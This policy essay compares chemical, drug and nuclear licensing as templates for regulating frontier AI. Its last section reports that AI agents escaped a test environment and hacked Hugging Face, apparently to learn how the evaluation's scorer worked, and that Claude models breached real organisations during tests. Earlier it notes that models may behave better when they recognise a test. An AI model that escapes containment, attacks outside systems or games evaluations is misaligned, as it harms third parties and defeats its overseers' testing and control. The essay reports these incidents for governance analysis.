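### Chemicals and the regulator's burden

Congress chose nearly the opposite rule for most industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 substances already in use stay on the market without testing. A company that wanted to make a new one had to notify the EPA 90 days in advance, but did not have to run safety tests first. If the agency did not act in time, production could begin. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), Congress's auditors reported that only about 15% of these notices contained any health or safety test data.

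The EPA could order tests, but it first had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and either exposed many people to it or released a lot of it. For many substances, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. By 2005 it had required them for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 original substances. The 62,000 included PFOA, the Teflon chemical. DuPont had to report signs of danger, but this duty did not require the company to look for them.

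Even when the EPA found a danger, it still had to justify acting on it, and the asbestos case shows how hard that was. Breathing asbestos fibres causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that is nearly always fatal. The agency spent ten years reviewing more than 100 studies, and in 1989 it issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

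Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule. Nobody seriously disputed that asbestos was dangerous, but the Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure, and the agency had compared a complete ban only with doing nothing. The court said it should have weighed the costs and benefits of intermediate options, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses. It also faulted the agency for ignoring the dangers of substitutes, including the possibility that cars with asbestos-free brake linings would crash more often.

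The judges found some of the costs absurd. Banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over 13 years. They said swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people in that time.

The court's criticism was reasonable for those products. But the EPA had to defend its decision for each product, using figures that the manufacturers were often better placed to supply, and the products stayed on sale in the meantime. After losing on a substance as well studied as asbestos, the agency did not complete another ban of an existing chemical under this power for more than 25 years.

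Congress reformed the Act in 2016. The EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. It still considers cost when choosing how to regulate the risk, but it no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. It can also order tests more easily. A company can no longer start making a new chemical just because the review period has run out, since the EPA must first make a decision about the chemical's risk. For chemicals already on the market, the EPA still bears the burden of persuasion, but it now has deadlines for reviewing them.

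In March 2024, 33 years after its defeat, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it. Under President Trump, the agency told a court in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped that plan a few weeks later. In September 2025 it proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of deciding whether the chemical as a whole presents an unreasonable risk. House Republicans published a draft bill in January 2026 that would also speed up decisions on new chemicals.

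### No data, no market

The European Union's law on chemicals, known as REACH, came into force in 2007 and applies to both old and new substances. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its properties and hazards. Larger quantities require more tests. Under the regulation's "no data, no market" rule, a company may not sell the substance without a registration.

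Companies had until 31 May 2018 to register the last of the substances already in use. By then they had submitted about 88,000 registrations for some 21,500 substances. Because the law made data a condition of sale, companies had in about ten years compiled files on thousands of chemicals that they had been selling for decades without such files.

Many of the files were poor. In 2018 the European Chemicals Agency completed 286 detailed checks and asked for more information in about three-quarters of them, though this share overstates the problem because the agency chose files it suspected were deficient. German government scientists screened the files on the highest-volume chemicals more systematically and found that roughly a third fell short. The agency had at first used software to check whether files were complete, but the software could not assess the quality of the entries. The agency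 also had no straightforward power to cancel a registration for inadequate data, so a company could usually keep selling its chemical while it argued about missing tests.

Registration imposes only a burden of production, since the agency does not approve the substance. REACH also forbids the use of some of the most dangerous chemicals, such as certain carcinogens, after a set date unless a company obtains an authorisation. The company must show that it can adequately control the risks or, if it cannot, that the benefits outweigh them and no suitable alternative exists. But to restrict any other chemical, EU authorities must show that the risk is unacceptable, much as in the United States.

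In 2025 the European Commission considered making registrations expire after ten years and allowing the agency to revoke deficient ones. It had planned to propose a revised law by the end of the year, but in September its internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the plan a negative opinion, and the proposal was delayed until 2026.

In both systems, companies can keep some of the data they submit confidential as trade secrets. The main practical difference is that a company can go on selling an old chemical of unknown safety in the United States without submitting anything, while in Europe it must at least submit a file, though the file may be poor.

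### What carries over to AI

Rules for AI often resemble the American approach to chemicals. A speaker in *An FDA for AI?*, a Tech Policy Press interview about using the drug model for AI, says that many jurisdictions leave the burden with the regulator, whereas the FDA puts it on the developer. Leaving it with the regulator can lead to the kind of result seen with the 62,000 old chemicals.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to examine whether the FDA's approach would work better. It concludes that foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and may be as dangerous. It recommends requiring developers to get approval before putting such a model on the market.

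The incentive to be honest with the regulator should carry over to AI. A drug company that misleads the FDA about one drug can expect trouble with the next, and Carpenter and Ezell note that most of its future profits depend on drugs not yet approved. An AI developer that releases several models a year would have even more reason to protect its reputation with a regulator. AI Now adds that technology firms treat fines as a routine expense, which they could not do with a refusal of approval.

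The FDA also has help that an AI regulator would lack. Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, so a wrongly approved drug does not automatically reach patients. Few people outside a developer can do the same with an AI model.

Regulators can license drugs such as lithium without knowing how they work, partly because a drug trial examines a fixed product in a defined use and looks for harms that doctors know how to measure. This is the precedent most likely to appeal to AI developers, since it suggests that a regulator could license a model nobody can interpret if the tests were good enough. But frontier AI is harder to test in this way, because the product is less fixed, its uses are less defined, and its harms are harder to measure.

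A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers update AI models often, and other companies can retrain them or connect them to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that such changes can alter a model's risks, which makes it difficult to say when it has become a new product that needs a new approval. The FDA's rules for medical devices that use AI offer a partial solution. A manufacturer can describe in advance the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and then make those changes without applying again. This works for an expected improvement in a program that reads X-rays, but it is less useful when the developer of a general-purpose model cannot predict what the next round of training will produce.

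The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it could reject thalidomide as a sedative and later accept it for cancer. A general-purpose model can be used for tasks as different as writing a student's essay and looking for flaws in a bank's software. AI Now therefore thinks FDA-style approval best suits individual applications. A regulator can test whether an AI system that helps doctors detect tumours is effective and safe, but testing the underlying model for every possible harm may be impossible. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that the FDA's methods suit narrow products, but still wants the model itself to require approval, because a flaw there can spread to everything built on it. It would also require a second approval for high-risk applications.

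The case for requiring approval of the model itself is stronger for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, because someone who wants to misuse a model will not seek approval for their application.

Measurement is the hardest problem. Toxicologists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, so the FDA knows what to look for and has statistics to compare with the results. No comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of regulators' financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested and may behave better during the test, which a drug cannot do. A large trial that finds no harm is therefore much stronger evidence of safety for a drug than for a model.

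For AI, even a correct decision at the point of sale might come too late. A drug that fails its trials does no harm if nobody takes it, but thieves could steal and use an unreleased AI model, and its developer might use it internally. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled mainly on aircraft certification, would therefore require permission before training as well as before release. Drug law similarly requires a company to get permission before it first tests a drug on people.

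Critics of an "FDA for AI" see value in some of the FDA's procedures. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, calls FDA-style approval undesirable for AI but considers the White House's informal vetting of models in 2026 worse in some respects. It argues that the FDA has to give technical grounds tied to specific risks, while AI companies faced restrictions without knowing what standard they had failed to meet.

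Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an approval system for frontier AI. They think regulators could develop one gradually by learning from lighter rules and better tests, as the FDA did over most of a century. Congress gave the FDA its main powers in 1938 and 1962, after drugs had killed or maimed people. Congress could learn from those disasters and pass better laws, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks might leave no such chance.

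## Licensing an operator: nuclear reactors and hazardous chemical plants

A reactor's safety depends a good deal on who runs it, because even a well-designed plant can melt down if its staff misread a gauge or its owner puts off repairs. It also becomes dangerous as soon as its operators start the chain reaction, before it has sold any electricity. Governments therefore license the operator as well as checking the design, and they monitor the plant for as long as it runs.

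In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires the regulator to find, before granting a licence, that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The applicant must persuade the regulator that the plant meets this test. The Act does not define adequate protection, but a federal appeals court held in 1987 that it does not mean zero risk. The court also held that the regulator may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, but may consider it when requiring protection beyond that level.

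### Permission to build and permission to run

Traditionally, a company needs a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. It submits a preliminary safety analysis for the permit and a final one for the licence, so it may start building while some safety questions remain open.

An early case tested how many safety questions could remain unresolved when the government allowed a reactor to be built. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build Fermi 1, an experimental type of power reactor, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission then both regulated and promoted nuclear power. Its expert advisory committee reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. The Commission granted the construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the report.

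Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the Commission. The majority reasoned that the company was building at its own risk, since the Commission still had to make a full safety finding before the reactor could run. Two dissenting judges replied that once a company has spent millions, momentum favours it. Fermi 1 got its licence. In October 1966 a metal plate that the builders had added late in the project as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

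Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and run a reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, settles most safety questions before construction and later checks that the finished plant matches what it approved. An applicant can save work by choosing a design that the NRC has already certified, which is a kind of product licence. This partly meets the dissenters' objection, because the company commits most of its money after the safety questions are settled. But the licence fixes more details in advance, which makes changes during construction harder.

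### Working out how a reactor might fail

In the older part of a safety analysis, the applicant works out whether the plant would survive a set of accidents. For example, the applicant assumes that the largest cooling pipe breaks, the plant loses outside power and a piece of emergency equipment fails. It must then show that the metal tubes holding the fuel would stay below about 1,200°C. This method does not estimate the probability of any of these events.

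Probabilistic risk assessment supplies the probabilities. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to go wrong next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. Provided the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of damage by this route is

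1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000.

If both generators stand in the same basement, and a flood or a shared fault disables both one time in 500, the yearly chance rises sixfold, to about 1 in 83,000, although each generator alone is almost as reliable as before. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators.

Adding up all the paths gives the core-damage frequency, which is how often engineers expect a reactor's fuel to overheat badly enough to damage the core. The NRC uses 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark. For 100 reactors, slightly more than the United States has, that comes to

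100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 expected events a year,

or one a century. This is only an average. The chance of at least one such event in a given century is about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

Damage to a reactor's core does not always cause a public disaster. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material, and people nearby received less radiation on average than they would from a chest X-ray.

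The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Counting one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, five cores have melted, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. That is worse than the NRC's benchmark, though the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and the three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause. Five events are too few to test the much lower estimates for newer designs, such as Westinghouse's estimate that its AP1000 reactor would suffer core damage about once every 2 million reactor-years.

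The first large study of this kind, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, appeared in 1975 and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It began with a stuck valve and got worse when operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had used the method to identify these weak points, even though its estimate of the chance of a core melt was too uncertain to trust much. The team had ranked small leaks and human error as bigger dangers than the huge pipe break on which regulators had concentrated.

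### After the licence

An American nuclear reactor's operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the operator can apply to renew it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally bases at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and they go there every working day. The operator can make minor changes without the NRC's approval, but needs a licence amendment for any change that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident. The operator first decides whether a change needs an amendment, and inspectors can check that decision.

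Once a plant has its licence, part of the burden of proof shifts to the regulator. To impose a new requirement that goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC must generally show that it would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. This protects a company that has invested billions under the old rules, but makes it harder for the state to act on what it learns later.

Continuing oversight can also fail because regulators hesitate to impose costs. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at several reactors and drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for inspection by the end of December. After the owner objected, the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's resident inspectors had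 not recognised the problem. The agency's inspector general concluded that it had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company money. The owner later admitted that its employees had misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28 million.

### Letting the operator argue its own case

British law tells the operator less about how to achieve safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation grants a site licence with 36 standard conditions, many of which require the operator to make "adequate arrangements" for things such as training or maintenance. The operator chooses the arrangements and justifies them in a safety case. The operator must also reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If prosecuted for failing to do this, the operator has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

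An American applicant has traditionally had more detailed rules to follow. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that detailed rules are easier to enforce and give firms more certainty, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. They say broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding rules as knowledge improves. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. If either assumption is wrong, they think more rules might be preferable.

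British reactors are expensive despite goal-setting regulation. EDF, the French company building Hinkley Point C in Somerset, put the cost at £18 billion in 2016 and at £31 billion to £35 billion in 2024, both in 2015 prices. It claimed that adapting its existing design to British requirements had meant making 7,000 changes and using 35% more steel and 25% more concrete.

### Did licensing make reactors safe, or mainly expensive?

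Nuclear power has a very good safety record. Our World in Data, a research website, estimates that nuclear power has killed about 0.03 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 2.8 for gas and 24.6 for coal. Most of the gas and coal deaths come from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, and it would still be below 0.1 even if Chernobyl eventually caused the 4,000 deaths that UN agencies projected in 2005.

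These figures do not show how much of the credit belongs to licensing. Chernobyl offers a rough comparison, since the Soviet Union used the same basic science without a strong, independent regulator. Soviet engineers saw in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of this type of reactor instead of reducing it. Nobody fixed the flaw or made sure that operators understood it, and it contributed to the explosion three years later. A licensing body with the power to demand that information, and to refuse a licence while the flaw remained, might well have prevented the accident.

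Critics think American regulators went far beyond what safety required. In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump noted that the country authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed. Only two of those the NRC has authorised since have entered commercial operation. He accused the NRC of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of doing so, including pollution from the power plants used instead. In NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem.

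If unnecessary regulation did keep reactors from being built, it led to deaths from air pollution. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million such deaths by replacing fossil fuels, and every reactor that a utility gave up in favour of coal would have prevented more.

American reactors did become more expensive to build. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that some reactors begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Those still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. After the accident, builders had to redo finished work to meet new safety requirements. South Korea also licenses its reactors, but its costs fell by about half over several decades while it repeatedly built standard designs.

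Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase in American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

The two reactors in Trump's comparison, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, also suggest that much of the trouble comes after the licence. The NRC licensed them in February 2012. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost roughly $35 billion in total, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. The NRC has granted combined licences for 14 reactors, but companies abandoned or never started the other 12, mainly because gas was cheap and reactors were expensive to build.

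Delay is most expensive during construction. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 8% pays $800 million in interest for each year that a nearly finished reactor stands idle, whereas a year's delay before it borrows the money costs far less. A regulator that changes its requirements halfway through construction can therefore do more financial damage than one that takes an extra year to review the application.

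Licensing probably made American reactors safer and more expensive, but it is only part of the reason companies built so few. Faster reviews alone are unlikely to make reactors common.

### The American overhaul

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress tried to speed up licensing by telling the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC has since cut the fees it charges advanced-reactor applicants by more than half, according to *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026). Greenwald runs the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for faster licensing but also wants an independent NRC.

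Trump's order of May 2025 went further. It requires the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on an application to build and run a new reactor, and within a year on one to keep an existing reactor running. The NRC may suspend these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. Because the NRC charges applicants by the hour, the order also caps its fees to discourage it from overrunning. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish it.

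Reviews were already getting faster under the existing rules. Greenwald reports that TerraPower, which is building a new type of reactor, received its construction permit in March 2026 after 18 months instead of the scheduled 27.

The revision is behind schedule. In March 2026 the NRC expected to meet the deadline, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed several of the most important rules slipping into 2027. The table gives its expected dates.

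| Rule | Main change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New reactor types (Part 53) | Adds an optional route to a licence that relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment | Final since March 2026 |
| Federally tested designs | Lets applicants reuse evidence from reactors that other federal departments authorised | Final |
| Contested hearings | Sets deadlines for resolving objections to an application | Final, for cases announced from 3 December 2026 |
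| Advisory committee | Limits which safety questions outside experts review | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
| Microreactors (Part 57) | Creates a faster route for large numbers of small reactors | Proposed; final rule expected in January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Revises the NRC's framework for limiting exposure | Proposed; final rule expected in February 2027 |
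| Main licensing and oversight rules | Rewrites how the NRC licenses, sites and supervises reactors | Proposed; final rule expected on 26 February 2027 |

The last of these is a 553-page proposal, possibly the most consequential in a generation according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

Part 53 moves American practice closer to Britain's. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applicants propose their own risk measures and the targets for them. The final rule also drops an explicit requirement to keep public exposure to radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable". That standard is based on the assumption, which Trump's order calls unscientific, that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses.

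The hearing rule mostly changes the timing of hearings and leaves the standards for a licence the same. Hearings often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), partly because they waited for NRC staff to finish their review. Hearings will now run alongside the review, and most should end in about a year. The NRC also dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). This should help local groups that cannot afford a lawyer.

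Other changes could weaken outside scrutiny. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), whose warning about Fermi 1 the government ignored, will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals or regularly review the NRC's safety research.

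Some companies have also avoided an NRC licence for their first reactors. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), an enthusiastic account, counts seven new microreactor designs that achieved a chain reaction in 2026, five of them through Energy Department pilot programmes that authorise test reactors without an NRC licence. These were physics tests, and the next step is to produce sustained power.

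The new rule on federally tested designs lets companies use the test results when they apply to the NRC. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports objections that some of the data may be classified and that the other departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review each application independently and had not lowered its standards. But independent review requires experienced staff, and NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks".

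### Hazardous chemical plants

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso in northern Italy released a cloud of dioxin, a highly toxic compound, over nearby homes. European rules on industrial accidents are named after the town. The current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, covers about 12,000 sites and sets stricter requirements for those with larger quantities of dangerous substances. For example, a site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must have a policy for preventing major accidents, and one with 25 tonnes must also produce a safety report.

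In the report, the operator describes the accidents that could happen, how likely they are and how far the effects would reach. It must show that it has taken the measures needed to prevent them and limit the damage, and it must draw up an emergency plan. The operator submits the report before a new site starts operating and reviews it at least every five years. Authorities normally inspect these sites every year and must forbid operation if the safety measures are seriously deficient. The Directive does not itself require a licence, so the authority's main power under it is to stop a plant, though many national laws also require a permit.

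A safety report covers only the accidents its writers think of. In September 2001 a store of substandard ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed about 30 people. The factory had to meet the stricter duties of the previous Seveso directive, but its safety studies did not include an explosion in that store. The EU later extended the rules to cover such material.

The United States has rules for preventing chemical accidents. From 2007 it also had a separate program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or attacking the plants that held them. Companies reported their stocks of these chemicals, and the government decided which sites were high-risk. Those sites wrote their own security plans to meet general standards, and officials approved the plans and inspected the sites.

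The programme started badly. In 2013 Congress's auditors estimated that officials would need another seven to nine years to review the plans they already had. The same year, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The owner had never reported the depot's ammonium nitrate under the programme, so officials did not know to look at the site.

Results later improved, and Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* gives a government estimate that covered plants had increased their security measures by almost 60%. The chemical industry wanted Congress to renew the law. The House voted 409 to 1 to do so, but the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023).

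The government's authority expired on 28 July 2023. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* explains that the agency can no longer require about 3,300 high-risk sites to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. The sites also lost the means to vet staff for terrorist links. The agency's notice was still in place in September 2025. The agency still offers voluntary help through a programme called ChemLock, but one of its officials described this as "in no way a replacement" in Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security*. The regime had the support of the companies it regulated and nearly every member of the House, but it ended because Congress did not renew it before the expiry date Congress had set.

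### Reactors as a model for AI

Frontier AI has some of the features that make operator licensing practical. A few companies train the most capable models, and they need large data centres that are hard to hide. As with a reactor, the danger can begin before any sale and continue long afterwards. An operator licence could cover the company's security, staff and working practices throughout, while a drug-style approval would miss much of the danger.

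Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) use the NRC as one of their templates for approving AI development. They compare a reactor's built-in accident protection to measures such as isolating a model from outside networks and preventing anyone from copying it elsewhere. They would require developers to make a safety case for releasing a model before starting to develop it, much as a combined licence settles most safety questions before construction. But they worry that government procedure may be too slow for AI. Even the 18-month limit for new reactors would be very long for a company that releases several models a year.

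Fermi 1 shows the risk of licensing construction and operation separately. Because training a frontier model is expensive, a developer that has finished a training run will press hard for permission to use the model. The state would find it easier to refuse before the run, but it would know much less about the model at that point.

The safety analysis is harder to transfer. Reactor physics is well understood, so engineers can calculate what happens to the fuel if a pump stops. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation of what an AI model will do after another month of training. Reactor engineers also have decades of records on how often valves stick and generators fail to start, and a long list of ways accidents begin. An AI developer could draw the same kind of diagram, but would have to guess many of the probabilities and would miss some of the paths. If Rasmussen's team greatly understated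 its uncertainty about pumps and pipes, a figure such as "1 in 10,000 model-years" would deserve very little trust today.

In the early years of nuclear power, regulators had no good estimates of accident probabilities and relied on distance instead. Under an American rule of thumb from 1950, a reactor's distance from the public, in miles, should be a hundredth of the square root of its heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor, which produces 3 million kilowatts of heat, would need about 17 miles. Containment buildings later allowed companies to build reactors much closer to towns.

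A regulator could similarly require an AI developer to isolate a model that nobody understands. But isolation is more fragile for a model than for a reactor, because a model can be copied. A thief who gets the model's weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow, and withdrawing the developer's licence would not stop those copies from running.

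## What a licence for frontier AI would require

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They acted without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that prompts models to break into computer systems, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

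Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed another hacking incident in September. On 1 September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattack capability, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Safeguards make the public version refuse advanced cyberattack requests.

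These events show that the models can break into real systems, which is good evidence of a hazard but weaker evidence about the size of the risk. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that none of the disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. Under premise 4, the state doesn't have to wait for harm on that scale. But if it wants to use a licence, it has to decide what to license, when developers must apply, and which developers need one. The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of each choice because some kinds of licence would not have applied to it.

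### Models, companies, computers or uses

A state could license each model, as it approves each drug. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, is one of the first detailed cases for regulating frontier AI. It is mainly about models, and gives three reasons why they are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model that many people can use, and a model can spread quickly beyond its developer's control. One of the paper's options for enforcing safety standards is a licence, which would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and perhaps before developing one. Under a supervisory authority, the developer could release the model without prior permission and be held accountable afterwards.

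A state could instead license the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules should apply to the largest developers as organisations rather than to individual models. Much of the danger depends on how a company protects its systems and uses them internally, and those practices affect all its models. Developers also keep finding ways to improve models without a larger training run, which makes it hard to say which models the rules should cover. Their argument is about whom to regulate, so one can accept it without supporting a licence.

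The Hugging Face breach supports their view. OpenAI failed to contain a test, and a regulator that looked only at models ready for sale would have had no reason to examine how the company ran its tests. An operator licence could have set conditions for testing, as a reactor licence does for maintenance and training.

The third option is to license the computing site. The state could require a licensed data centre to check that anyone who rents enough computers to train a frontier model has permission to train one. This would help the state find developers that had not applied. But the owner of a data centre often can't tell what its customers' programs are doing, and a developer might split its work between several sites or rent computers abroad.

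Finally, a state could license particular uses, such as screening job applicants. This would make testing easier, as with medical AI, but it would not have helped with the hack of Hugging Face in July, because nobody would have sought a licence for that use.

A state can combine these options. For catastrophic risks, the company licence seems the most useful starting point, because it can cover a model that the company has not released and may never release.

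### Before training, internal use or release

The most detailed design for a true licence is Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe*, the proposal modelled on aircraft certification. It would apply to a company that plans to train a model with more computing power than a set threshold.

1. Before training, the company describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how its capabilities will develop. The regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place, then grants a training authorisation.
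2. While the company trains the model under monitoring, the regulator lists everything the company must show before release, and the company plans an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the results meet every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for releasing the model and the precautions the company must continue to take.

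The company has to show that it meets the requirements, the regulator decides whether it has, and the model stays off the market if it hasn't. This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Premise 2 requires.

During training, the regulator can check the company's estimates from the first step. Suppose the company predicts that a half-trained model will complete 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and it completes 60%. The regulator then knows that the company does not understand how the model is developing, even if 60% is not dangerous in itself. It could pause training before the company spends the rest of its training budget.

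Salvador lists unauthorised deployment, including use inside the company, as one of five major challenges for the scheme. A developer can run thousands of copies of a new model on its own computers while waiting for permission to sell it. The copies might write the company's software or help to train the next model, and some might escape. A licence that applied only to release would leave all this unregulated.

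A training authorisation would have covered the July evaluation if its security conditions continued to apply after training ended. It is less clear whether the authorisation would have prevented the breach. The regulator would have needed to notice a weakness in the test environment that OpenAI had missed, or to require enough separation from the internet that the weakness did not matter.

### Which developers need a licence

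To avoid licensing every student who trains a small language model, most proposals base the need for a licence first on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate beforehand. A common threshold in American proposals is 10²⁶ calculations.

To see how much that is, suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of its capacity. The chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the training run needs

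10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. With 30,000 chips, this would take about 96 days. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the bill comes to about $139 million.

A licensing threshold based on training compute gets out of date in two ways. If developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with half as much computing each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only an eighth as many in three years, so an equally dangerous model would no longer need a licence. And as computers get cheaper, more companies will train models above the threshold, including many models that are no longer near the frontier.

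A threshold in dollars, by contrast, allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. At the prices above, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If prices halve, it buys twice as many, so a developer can train a larger model without reaching the threshold. This keeps small companies exempt, but it also exempts more capable models.

The threshold could depend on the company's revenue or spending instead of the compute used in training. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, combines all three measures. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" one has also had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The heavier duties apply only to the larger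 companies.

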